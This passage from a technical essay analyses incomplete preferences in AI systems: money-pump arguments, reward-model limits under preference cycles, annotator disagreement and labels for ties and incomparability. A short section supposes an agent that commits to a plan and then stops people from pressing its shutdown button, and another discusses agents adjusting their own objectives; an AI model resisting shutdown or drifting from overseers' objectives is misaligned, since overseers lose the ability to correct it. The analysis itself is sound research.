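Caution is the most doubtful step because it has the agent treat its own later choice as a risk. The agent will decide whether to keep A+ at offer 4, yet it accepts a worse answer to avoid that risk. Gustafsson can reply that the agent's preferences don't rule out taking B at offer 4. The dispute is therefore about whether options the agent has already turned down can affect what it does next.

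### Remembering and planning

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes that an agent should never choose an option that is worse than one it previously turned down. An agent that has swapped A+ for B would then refuse A. In the longer series, an agent that has declined A would also decline A−, and one that has declined B+ would also decline B. Declining the first offer could then lead only to A+ or B+, so the agent would have no reason to settle for A. The agent never has to act against its preferences, because the policy applies only when it is choosing between options it finds incomparable.

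In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) develops a general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent considers whole plans and may pick any acceptable one, provided that no other available plan was better at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that under this rule, the agent is neither required nor permitted to choose a plan that is worse than another available one. The result also holds under uncertainty, but if the agent picks a new plan at each step, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards from the last choice doesn't need this condition.

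Resolute choice goes further by having the agent pick a plan at the start and follow it even when it later prefers to do something else. Gustafsson asks how this would work. If adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, the original preferences still seem to be at fault. If it removes the agent's ability to deviate, the agent has an extra option that the original problem didn't include, as when Odysseus has himself tied to the mast. And if the agent values sticking to the plan for its own sake, it cares about something that no longer gives it a reason to act.

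An agent with incomplete preferences needs only a milder kind of resoluteness, following its plan unless it prefers not to. Gustafsson accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this. But he sees nothing irrational in deviating when the agent doesn't prefer the plan, since the lost chance of keeping A+ is a sunk cost.

Gustafsson may be right about rationality, but a developer can prevent losses even if deviating from the policy is rational. The developer only needs to build a system that follows the policy, which the system can do without giving up anything it prefers. Gustafsson's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that incomplete preferences are rational than to the claim that a system with such preferences can avoid losses.

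### Do these policies complete the agent's preferences?

An objection in the comments on Petersen's article is that once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as though it had complete preferences. This matters for shutdown because, if "button pressed" and "button not pressed" are incomparable, the agent might pick a plan that leads to one of them and then stop people from changing the outcome.

Petersen distinguishes between the plans that the agent's preferences allow and the one it happens to pick. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare hay with water and sets off towards the hay. We can now predict that it will end up at the hay, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water. This distinction is a good answer about preferences, but it is less reassuring about shutdown, where people care about what the agent does.

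Petersen also proves limits on how far the process can go when unforeseen options appear. Suppose the options fall into groups, and two options are comparable if and only if they are in the same group. The agent's choice then stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups. The ibuprofen answers form three such groups under Pareto dominance (A and A+, B and B+, and C alone), so the choice among A+, B+ and C stays open.

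Larger sets of answers rarely divide into groups so neatly. An answer with usefulness 3 and safety 2 would be worse than both A+ and B+, and so comparable with each, even though A+ and B+ are incomparable with each other. The theorem about groups would then no longer apply. Petersen's more basic result would still cover A+, B+ and C, because it requires only that the available options be mutually incomparable and that no other option beat them.

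These policies also depend on memory, which is a problem for a chatbot that answers each user separately. It might give up 3 points of usefulness for 1 point of safety on one question, and 3 points of safety for 1 point of usefulness on another. Pareto dominance allows both choices, but together they lose 2 points on each dimension. If the totals matter, the chatbot has to plan across conversations or narrow its range of weights. With w from 0.4 to 0.6, it would make neither trade.

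### Identifying and resolving hard choices

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang divides the difficulty into two problems. The identification problem is that current AI agents can't recognise when options are incomparable. The resolution problem is that even an agent that could recognise this couldn't form a preference by deliberating, the way people sometimes do.

According to Wang, the two usual designs, a weighted total and a list of Pareto-optimal options, cannot identify incomparable options. A weighted total ranks or ties every pair, and the list can include pairs that people would easily rank. Wang describes a study that simulated hundreds of policies for allocating livers for transplant. Each policy would automatically rank the patients for every organ. The researchers compared the policies on total deaths, regional fairness and other outcomes. They could rule out dominated policies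 but left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

Wang thinks the identification problem makes alignment harder in three ways. Any set of exact weights would misrepresent values that have no exact exchange rate. People may distrust an agent that never finds a decision hard. And training on choices may treat arbitrary picks as preferences.

The problem seems easier to solve than Wang's description of AI agents as "optimisers" suggests. Wang proposes a group of reward models that must agree. All of these models are optimisers, yet comparing their rankings can distinguish a tie from a conflict. Choosing the right models is harder, because their disagreements show incomparability only if each model represents a reasonable way to weigh the values.

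Wang also argues that a language model that calls a choice hard is only playing the part of a decision-maker, and extends this to models that take actions. The extension is less convincing, because a system that sends a user a dose affects that user whether or not it weighed usefulness against safety in any deeper sense.

Wang considers three ways an AI system could respond once it has identified a hard choice: ask a person, pick arbitrarily, or resolve the choice by adjusting its own objectives. A developer could also set a fixed default.

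### Does every selection hide a weighting?

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that keeping several objectives separate only postpones the trade-off. When the system acts, it must either weight the objectives implicitly, break ties arbitrarily, which forfeits its claim to be aligned, or ask a person every time, which doesn't scale.

Part of this objection can be proved. Suppose a rule is path independent and always returns exactly one output. If it picks x from a set, it must also pick x when choosing only between x and any other member y. Suppose the rule first chooses from the set without y, then chooses between that winner and y. Path independence requires the final choice to be x, so x must also have won the first round. The output chosen from any set therefore beats every other member in pairwise comparisons. This rules out cycles, so the rule must follow a complete ranking.

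**A fixed default** is the clearest case. "Send the safest answer on the shortlist" always gives B+, as would a weighted sum with a very small weight on usefulness. But the hidden ranking need not be a weighted sum of the scores. "Send the answer whose lower score is highest" gives C, which no weight would choose. A default that depends on the starting point can avoid a single ranking. If the system keeps its current answer unless it finds a better one, it will stay with A+ or B+, whichever it starts with. This also protects it from the trades above, but the user's answer then depends on where the system happened to start.

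**Randomising** also avoids a fixed ranking. A system that tosses a coin to choose between A+ and B+ differs from one that gives the two dimensions equal weight, although the answers tie at w = 0.5. If A+'s usefulness rose to 10, the equal-weight system would always send A+, while the coin-tossing system could keep choosing at random. Its random choices would still reflect people's values to some extent, because it would never send A or B.

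The developer still faces the trade-off when setting the probabilities. Sending A+ to 70% of users and B+ to the rest averages 7.5 for usefulness and 4.5 for safety, while an even split averages 6.5 and 5.5, so neither policy dominates the other. Wang adds that randomising is quick and uses few resources, but breaks the causal link between the agent's internal state and its choice, which makes it harder to hold the agent accountable.

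Developers also need a way to compare random policies. Suppose A+ and B+ are better versions of answers A and B. One policy sends A+ if a fair coin lands heads and B+ if it lands tails. Another uses the same coin but sends B on heads and A on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the two answers are incomparable, so a principle that compares the policies one coin result at a time permits either. But the first policy is as likely to send A+ as the second is to send A, and the same is true of B+ and B. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that rationality requires us to prefer the first policy in cases like this.

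**Asking a person** moves the decision outside the system. The chatbot could ask whether the user wants a dose or would rather check the risks with a pharmacist first. It needn't ask about A or B, which were already eliminated as dominated, so it has to ask only when the answers left on the shortlist really differ. Spizzirri is right that this won't work for every decision, including those a self-driving car must make quickly. He also objects that facts about what people choose can't establish what the system ought to do. This objection is stronger against learning a general rule from the user's reply than against following that reply once, because the user has the authority to decide which answer to receive.

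Whether an agent has reason to ask depends on how it interprets people's choices. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, an agent can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person who can switch it off. The agent is always willing to defer if she is perfectly rational, but if she makes mistakes, it will stay under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants. Someone who has to choose between incomparable options may reverse her choice from one day to the next, and the agent could mistake the reversal for an error. Letting her report that she can't choose would avoid this.

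**Committing to a weighting** brings back what Spizzirri describes, but lets other people inspect and challenge the decision. If a medical team sets w at 0.3, the system sends B+. Spizzirri mainly objects to specifications that stop responding to events after they are set, so a weighting that the team regularly revises is partly consistent with his position.

The risks are greater if the agent makes the commitment itself. Wang warns that if an agent can change its objectives, they may drift from ours and the agent may become harder to interpret, and that people may want to keep some trade-offs for themselves. But an agent that resolves a choice may be easier to hold accountable than one that chooses at random, if we can hold AI agents accountable at all. Wang reaches no overall verdict. A developer could limit the risk by letting the agent choose a weight only within a range that people have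 approved, although Wang doubts that this would be easy to distinguish from fuller autonomy.

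## What a single learned reward can and cannot represent

Many developers never explicitly choose how to weight different values. They train a system on a single learned reward, and the labels determine the trade-offs. Such a reward gives a complete, transitive ranking of outputs even when the labels are inconsistent, so checking it for cycles can't reveal the inconsistency. The important questions are whether the human comparisons are consistent enough for some reward to reproduce them, and what training produces when they aren't.

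### Three levels of consistency

Let p(x, y) be the share of labellers who prefer x to y. Suppose at least half prefer x to y and at least half prefer y to z. Three conditions, from weakest to strongest, constrain p(x, z).

| Condition | What it requires of p(x, z) | If 60% prefer x to y and 60% prefer y to z |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least one half | At least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of p(x, y) and p(y, z) | At least 60% |
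| Bradley–Terry | One exact value, fixed by the other two | 69% |

When no pair splits exactly evenly, weak stochastic transitivity means that majority preferences never form a cycle. Any model in which the probability of preferring x to y rises with x's reward minus y's satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If the labels violate strong stochastic transitivity, replacing the logistic function with the normal cumulative distribution function won't help.

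The Bradley–Terry condition concerns log-odds, the logarithm of p(x, y)/p(y, x). Under the model, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference in reward, and differences around a triangle cancel:

$$\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(y,x)} + \log\frac{p(y,z)}{p(z,y)} + \log\frac{p(z,x)}{p(x,z)} = 0.$$

Conversely, if this sum is zero for every triple, Bradley–Terry rewards exist. We can give one output a reward of 0 and every other output its log-odds against that one.

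A conflict between values can break the stronger conditions without causing a cycle. For example, the reviewer described earlier, whose weight on usefulness varies a little around one half, always picks A+ over A, splits evenly between A and B, and picks A+ over B about 87% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require her to pick A+ over B every time. If a developer fits Bradley–Terry rewards to equal numbers of these three comparisons, the best fit predicts that she picks A+ over A 94% of the time, A+ over B 93% of the time and B over A 56% of the time. The fitted model therefore understates how often she picks A+ over A and predicts a preference for B over A that she doesn't have.

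### A fitted reward can reverse a majority

Even when majority preferences contain no cycles, so that some reward orders every pair as the majority does, training may not find that reward. If every pair has the same number of labels, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. They therefore rank answers by average share of wins, as the Borda count voting rule does. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites an earlier proof of this equivalence.

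Suppose 55% of labellers prefer A+ to B+, 60% prefer A+ to B, and 95% prefer B+ to B. A majority prefers A+ to each of the others, but B+ gets the highest reward because it wins 70% of its comparisons on average, while A+ wins 57.5%. The fitted model predicts that only 41% of labellers prefer A+ to B+.

B+ comes first because the data include B, which it beats easily. If the data included A instead, and 95% of labellers preferred A+ to A, then A+ would come first. The ranking of the two best answers would therefore depend on which weaker version the developer collected. Dong and colleagues also cite Hollender and Kraiczy, who show that suitably reweighting the loss makes the fitted reward agree with majority preferences when those preferences are consistent.

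### A cycle that no reward can fit

Now suppose labellers fall into three equal groups with these rankings, best first:

- A+, C, B+
- C, B+, A+
- B+, A+, C

Each labeller is consistent, but two-thirds of them prefer A+ to C, two-thirds prefer C to B+, and two-thirds prefer B+ to A+. The log-odds in each comparison are log 2, so they sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, around this cycle. Under Bradley–Terry, they would have to sum to zero.

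The best-fitting rewards are all equal, so they predict an even split on every pair. The average loss is then 0.693 per comparison, while a model that predicted the true two-thirds would reach 0.637. The difference looks small in a training log, and the rewards look the same as they would for an ordinary three-way tie.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that changing the formula that links rewards to probabilities doesn't help here. The only requirement is that x gets a higher reward than y whenever a majority prefers x to y. If no pair is tied, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. This is the earlier representation theorem for finite sets, applied to majority preferences instead of one person's. Unlike Arrow's theorem, it concerns one given set of majority preferences,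 not every possible combination of individual rankings.

We only need to check triples to find cycles. Suppose w beats x, x beats y, y beats z and z beats w, and compare w with y. If y wins, then w, x and y form a cycle of three. If w wins, then w, y and z form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

### How likely are cycles?

Cycles are uncommon with only three answers. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the share of labellers holding each of the six possible rankings, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

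With many answers, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain under their assumptions. If at least three labellers each choose a ranking of n answers at random, the probability of a cycle is at least

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. The probability approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. Dong and colleagues describe it as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but the bound doesn't depend on adding any.

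Suppose three labellers each rank the answers at random. Their majority preferences over any three particular answers form a cycle with probability 1/18. If we divide the answers into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least about 44% with 30 answers and above 99% with 300.

Completely random rankings are unrealistic, so Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for the Luce model, in which some answers are better than others. Each answer has a positive weight. A labeller picks the first-place answer with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the second-place answer from the rest in the same way, and so on. The result requires the weights to stay between two fixed limits, however many answers there are.

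This result is weaker than it may seem, because one cyclic triple among the almost 4.5 million in the 300 answers is enough for it to hold. The theorem doesn't establish how many comparisons the best reward would get wrong, or whether the cycle involves answers that anyone would want to send.

Real disagreement also has more structure than these models allow. Suppose every labeller ranks answers by a weighted sum of usefulness and safety, and labellers differ only in their weights. For any two answers, the labellers who prefer the more useful one are those whose weight on usefulness is above some cutoff. The labeller with the median weight is therefore always on the majority's side, so the majority ranking is the same as hers and can't cycle. The cycle among A+, C and B+ requires a third of labellers to rank C first, but no choice of weights puts C first. With three dimensions, majorities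 can cycle in the same way as the dimensions did earlier, for example if a third of labellers care only about usefulness, a third only about safety and a third only about honesty.

Liu and colleagues recommend learning the preference probabilities directly. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, two copies of a language model are each trained to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the cycle above, this policy gives A+, C and B+ a third of the time each. A system that only maximises a scalar reward would settle on one answer, and Liu and colleagues point out that this answer may not be the majority's favourite even when there is one.

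They present this variety as a way to preserve minority preferences, but they also prove that Nash learning settles on a single answer exactly when a majority prefers that answer to each of the others. If 51% of labellers prefer A+ to every alternative, Nash learning always outputs A+, and the preferences of the other 49% have no effect. Under the Luce model, such winners become rare as the number of answers, n, grows. With three labellers, the probability of a winner falls roughly as 1/√n. If labellers differ only in how they weight two values, there is always a winner, barring ties.

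### What the embedding hides

Nobody could find a cycle in most reward models' training data, because each answer in a cycle must be compared with at least two others. Sun and colleagues point out that labellers typically compare each answer with only one other, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores reliably would take a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare language models, had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models.

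If the reward model could score every answer separately, it could fit all those labels perfectly but would learn nothing about new answers. It generalises by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it, and computing the reward from the embedding. Answers with the same embedding must get the same reward, so the embedding determines which disagreements the reward model can detect.

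Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor of the labels, into two parts. Let p be the true share of labellers who prefer one answer to another. Let p̃ be the average of p over all the pairs that the embedding cannot distinguish from this one. Then

$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

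Here Δr is the difference in reward, and D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting q when the true distribution is p. The embedding loss is the information that the embedding discards. The agreement cost is the part of the remaining pattern that the reward does not fit, and for some patterns no scalar can reduce it to zero.

The cycle among A+, C and B+ shows that the same excess loss can be embedding loss or agreement cost, depending on the embedding. Suppose the embedding records only whether an answer gives a dose, so that A+ and C look identical. One-third of labellers prefer A+ to B+ and two-thirds prefer C to B+, so the average preference over B+ is one half, which equal rewards fit exactly. The excess loss of 0.057 per comparison is then all embedding loss. A richer embedding that separates the three answers reduces the embedding loss to zero, but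 no single reward can fit the cycle, so the same 0.057 becomes agreement cost.

The agreement cost can arise without a majority cycle, because any triple whose log-odds don't sum to zero contributes to it. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the cost that grows with the square of this sum. The reviewer with varying weights would therefore produce some agreement cost, even though her choices never form a majority cycle.

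They measured both parts on synthetic data and on three sets of human preferences: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of kinds of sushi) and MT-Bench (judgments of chatbot conversations). For the real data, they embedded each joke, sushi type or response with a pretrained sentence encoder and varied the number of dimensions. With more dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. The same pattern appeared in MT-Bench, the only dataset that involves AI outputs.

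Dong and colleagues conclude that the largest embedding can be worse than a medium-sized one. Their decomposition alone doesn't support this. If a richer embedding keeps every distinction the poorer one made, every earlier reward is still available, because a reward can ignore the new information. With the best reward at each size, the agreement cost can never rise by more than the embedding loss falls. The minimum at a medium size must therefore have another cause, such as rewards that gradient descent hadn't fully fitted. In their experiments with direct preference optimization, they kept the language model fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group of indistinguishable answers, so those rewards weren't the best available either.

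The decomposition still helps diagnose the source of excess loss. A larger model may help if most of the excess is embedding loss. But if most of it is agreement cost that remains even with the best-fitting reward, a larger embedding won't remove it, and the developer needs something other than a scalar.

Training the embedding and the reward together doesn't guarantee a good balance. Dong and colleagues analyse a loop that refits the reward, then shifts the pool of answers towards those with higher rewards. Neither part of the loss necessarily falls from round to round, and the loop can reach a steady state only when all the remaining answers have the same reward. On synthetic data, the total excess loss rose over ten rounds.

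### Scoring pairs instead of answers

A general preference model assigns a score to each pair of answers instead of a reward to each answer. As in Bradley–Terry, the logistic function turns the score into the probability that the first answer is preferred to the second. The score must be skew-symmetric: swapping the two answers reverses its sign, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The score need not be a difference between two rewards, so for three answers A, B and C, the scores for A over B, B over C and C over A don't have to add up to zero.

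In the simplest version, the model represents each answer as a point on a circle. If x is at (x₁, x₂) and y is at (y₁, y₂), the score is

$$s(x,y) = \lambda\,(x_2y_1 - x_1y_2) = \lambda \sin(\theta_x - \theta_y),$$

where θ is each answer's angle and λ is a positive scale. Put B+ at 0°, C at 120° and A+ at 240°, and let λ be 0.80. C is 120° ahead of B+, A+ is 120° ahead of C, and B+ is 120° ahead of A+. Each of these scores is 0.80 × 0.866, or about 0.69, which gives a probability of two-thirds. The circle reproduces exactly the cycle that no scalar reward can fit.

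Full models use several circles and add their scores, each scaled by an amount that depends on the prompt. They still compute one embedding per answer, so the computation grows with the number of answers. Models that read both answers together can also represent cycles, but they have to process every pair.

A circle is much worse at representing an answer that is better than all the others. Suppose a sixth answer first asks which blood-pressure drug the user takes, and most labellers prefer it to A+, C and B+. On a circle, an answer beats only those less than 180° behind it. The three answers in the cycle are spread around the whole circle, so no position beats all of them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that adding circles can make room for such a winner, but that for any fixed number of circles, some cycles leave no room for one.

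Their solution is to add an ordinary reward to the circular score:

$$s(x,y) = r(x) - r(y) + \text{circular score}.$$

In the example, giving the sixth answer a reward 1 point above the others is enough for it to beat them all, because the circular score never exceeds 0.80 in either direction. Huang and colleagues tested this hybrid of a reward and a circular score on synthetic preferences with three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. The hybrid identified the winner sooner than a general preference model with two circles and ended with higher accuracy. A model with one circle never learned the cycle.

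The gains on real data are smaller. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four answers in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. The table shows average accuracy, and for the general preference and hybrid models it shows the better result of two sizes.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General preference | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
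| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

Some variations of the paper's own models change the scores by about as much as these gaps. Removing a constraint from the larger of the two Llama-based hybrid models raised its accuracy from 70.67% to 71.25%, above every result in the table. The paper also emphasises the hybrid's lead on questions with several equally valid answers, where it scored 74.51% with Llama, against 73.53% for Bradley–Terry. All the scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, so the lead appears to be one question. More fundamentally, a benchmark based on picking the best answer doesn't test whether a model can represent a cycle.

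Results from training language models are more impressive but harder to interpret. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a general preference model that used three circles. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge model to compare answers with a reference model's and corrects the win rate for length. Their method had a win rate of 56.51%, compared with 41.92% for a standard reinforcement learning method with a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size.

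Besides allowing cycles, their method puts the advantages from each circle on the same scale, so that none can dominate merely by having larger numbers, and adjusts their weights if training starts to exploit one of them. When Umer and colleagues used general preference models in two older training methods, the results were worse than with Bradley–Terry. With self-play preference optimization and the larger reward models, the length-corrected win rate was 39.45% against 42.55% for Bradley–Terry, and the average answer was 2,385 units long against 1,948. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from how the training method uses the separate scores, and may have little to do with cycles.

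### The cost of flexibility

A scalar reward lets one comparison inform many others. If labellers prefer A+ to A, and A to C, the model can predict that they prefer A+ to C even if they haven't compared the two. A model that allows any pattern of preferences can't make this inference, so it needs more labels to reach the same accuracy.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, work out the cost in a simple case. There are K answers, and n labellers compare each pair. A scalar reward really does explain the preferences, with the probability of preferring one answer equal to one half plus the difference in reward. One method estimates each pair from its own n labels. The other estimates each answer's reward from all K − 1 of its comparisons and then calculates the probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error on any pair is at most

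$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(K(K-1)/\delta)}{2n}} \quad\text{for separate pairs, and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}} \quad\text{for rewards.}$$

With 100 labels per pair and δ = 0.05, the bounds are:

| Number of answers | Separate pairs | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The ratio between the bounds grows roughly as the square root of K. The largest error matters because training pushes the language model towards answers that the preference model overrates, so a single large mistake can do more damage than many small ones.

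This argument compares upper bounds, and the actual errors could be closer together. It also favours the scalar reward by assuming that it is correct. If the preferences cycle, more labels keep improving the pairwise estimates but can't remove all of the reward method's error. Practical general preference models don't estimate every pair separately. They represent each answer by a few coordinates and use those in all its comparisons, so the number of labels they need should lie between the two. A developer with few labels and weak evidence of cycles probably does better with the scalar.

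### Equal rewards for a tie and for a conflict

A scalar reward fits the pairwise preferences perfectly if the log-odds around every triple sum to zero. Even then, equal rewards for answers A and B don't show whether labellers find them equally good or are split into two evenly sized camps with firm, opposite preferences.

Annotators often disagree firmly about which of two answers is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets that recorded each annotator's judgment separately. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. The paper counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2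 diverged.

Most of these disagreements weren't mistakes. Zhang and colleagues classified samples of the diverging pairs by hand, allowing several causes for each pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, while errors in the answers were a factor in 14% and 24%. Other common causes were formatting and prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation. More labels would reduce random noise but wouldn't resolve disagreements between people who want short answers and people who want long ones.

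A reward model that fitted these divisions well would give the two answers similar rewards, but the ones Zhang and colleagues tested often didn't. They trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict a single score from 1 to 5 for each answer, a combination of the annotators' separate scores. The table shows the average gap between the two answers' rewards.

| How annotators judged the pair | Average gap in reward |
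|---|---|
| They agreed on the better answer | 1.57 |
| Most called it a tie | 0.86 |
| They disagreed | 1.22 |
| They disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

When people disagreed strongly, the reward gap was closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie. One cause is that developers commonly reduce several labels to a single majority label, which makes a three-to-one split look unanimous. But Zhang and colleagues report that reward models trained on every annotator's label still scored one answer too far above the other. These reward models date from 2024, so the sizes of the gaps may not apply to current ones, but newer models that output a single number still can't distinguish a tie from a disagreement.

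Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. These models were better at identifying the pairs on which annotators disagreed, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But separate distributions have the same limitation as separate error bars unless the model also records how the answers' scores vary together.

Labels can often distinguish a tie from a conflict, because a small improvement breaks a tie. Suppose labellers split evenly between outputs A and B, and A+ is a slightly improved version of A. If the labellers are firmly divided over usefulness and safety, they will prefer A+ to A almost every time but still split nearly evenly between A+ and B. A scalar model that gives A and B the same reward cannot represent this, because it must predict the same result for A+ against A as for A+ against B.

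## Reward models that learn several dimensions

A reward model could score each output separately on each value dimension, which would distinguish a tie from a conflict. Whether it can learn those scores depends on what developers ask reviewers. Developers can let reviewers report that they can't choose between two answers, or ask them about each dimension separately.

### What a forced choice hides

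Most developers show a reviewer two answers and make her pick one. Benavoli and colleagues work out how this looks to the learner when she finds the two incomparable. As explained earlier, their model gives her a slightly different weight on usefulness for each choice. If that weight has average t and standard deviation τ, and x leads y by Δu on usefulness and by Δs on safety, she picks x with a probability of about

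$$\Phi\left(\frac{t\,\Delta u + (1-t)\,\Delta s}{\tau\,|\Delta u - \Delta s|}\right),$$

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The numerator is x's average lead, and the denominator acts as noise. This is why the earlier reviewer, with t at 0.5 and τ at 0.05, always picks A+ over A but sometimes picks B over A+. The average lead is the same in both comparisons, but the noise is 0.05 in the first and 0.45 in the second.

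A learner that assumes one utility function plus random errors will treat her choices of B as mistakes, but she judged both usefulness and safety correctly. The noise comes from the conflict between the two answers.

This misreading can make an assistant less willing to defer to the user. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she is rational and can report that two options are incomparable, neither acting at once nor doing nothing dominates deferring. This guarantee is weak because the assistant could still act without asking. Suppose the user has answer B, the assistant proposes A, and the two are incomparable to her. She keeps B unless A is better, so deferring leaves her with B and acting gives her A, and neither choice dominates the other. Benavoli and colleagues say the assistant would do nothing in such cases, but a developer would have to add that as a separate rule.

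Some evidence suggests that people choose better when they can decline to choose. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1992 study by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, who found that people put off decisions more often when the options conflict. It also cites a 2022 experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and others, in which people who could defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose.

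### Letting people keep several options

Benavoli and colleagues address this by showing a person a set of options and letting her keep as many as she likes. In their example, each option is a number with two hidden utilities. Offered 2.8 and 6.8, the simulated person keeps only 6.8, which is higher on both utilities. Offered 5.2 and 6.8, she keeps both, because each is higher on one. The learner then looks for two utility functions that explain what she kept and rejected. From 100 such choices among 60 options, it recovered both functions well, but only up to increasing transformations, so they can't be used to work out how much of one utility is worth how much of the other.

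Learning also requires knowing whether the person keeps every undominated option or only those that are best on at least one dimension. These rules give the same result for pairs but can give different results for larger sets, as answer C showed.

Benavoli and colleagues point out that keeping both members of a pair is also ambiguous, because a person with a single utility function would keep both if she couldn't detect the difference between them.

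### Ties and incomparability

Statisticians have had models with a third label, "equal", for over half a century. Let δ be x's reward minus y's. In the model that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967, the probability of preferring x is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + \theta e^{-\delta}}, \qquad \theta \ge 1.$$

The probability of preferring y has the same form with the sign of δ reversed, and a tie gets what is left. The logarithm of θ works like a margin, since x wins more than half the time only if δ exceeds it. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two preference probabilities:

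$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\delta/2} + e^{-\delta/2} + \nu}.$$

In both models, a tie is most likely when the rewards are equal and becomes less likely as they move apart. This is why neither can use a tie label to represent incomparability. Whatever rewards we give the four answers,

$$[r(A^+) - r(B)] + [r(B^+) - r(A)] = [r(A^+) - r(A)] + [r(B^+) - r(B)].$$

So at least one of the gaps on the left is as large as the smaller gap on the right. If 95% of reviewers prefer A+ to A and 95% prefer B+ to B, each model must predict that at least 95% prefer A+ to B or that at least 95% prefer B+ to A. But reviewers who can't compare the two kinds of answer would choose "neither" both for A+ and B and for B+ and A.

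A tie label is still worth having for real ties. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) calculate that if labellers have to pick a winner between answers they consider equal, and do so at random, the fitted Bradley–Terry rewards end up too close together. When the tie parameter θ is 3, equally good answers tie half the time, and a true reward gap of 1 shrinks to about 0.77. Their correction removes this bias from existing win-or-lose data. They tested tie labels using language models as labellers, because few human datasets record ties.

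### A model with four labels

Drago and colleagues give the reviewer four labels: x is better, y is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Each output has a utility on each of d objectives, and $\delta_i$ is x's lead on objective i. Their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model gives each label a score:

$$\begin{aligned}
h(x \text{ better}) &= \tfrac{1}{2}\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i\\
h(y \text{ better}) &= -\tfrac{1}{2}\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i\\
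h(\text{equal}) &= \alpha\\
h(\text{incomparable}) &= \gamma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2} + \beta
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average lead. The probability of a label is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all four labels. The score for "incomparable" grows as the leads spread out, and γ sets how sensitive the reviewer is to that spread. α and β set how readily she uses the last two labels.

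A leads B by 4 points of usefulness and trails it by 4 points of safety, so δ is (4, −4). The leads add up to 0, and the square root of the sum of their squares is √32, or about 5.66. With γ = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0, the four scores are 0, 0, 0.5 and 2.83. After exponentiation, the score for "incomparable" is 16.9 out of a total of 20.6, which gives it a probability of about 82%. The table shows two more pairs.

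| Pair | First is better | Second is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| A+ and B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| A+ and A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

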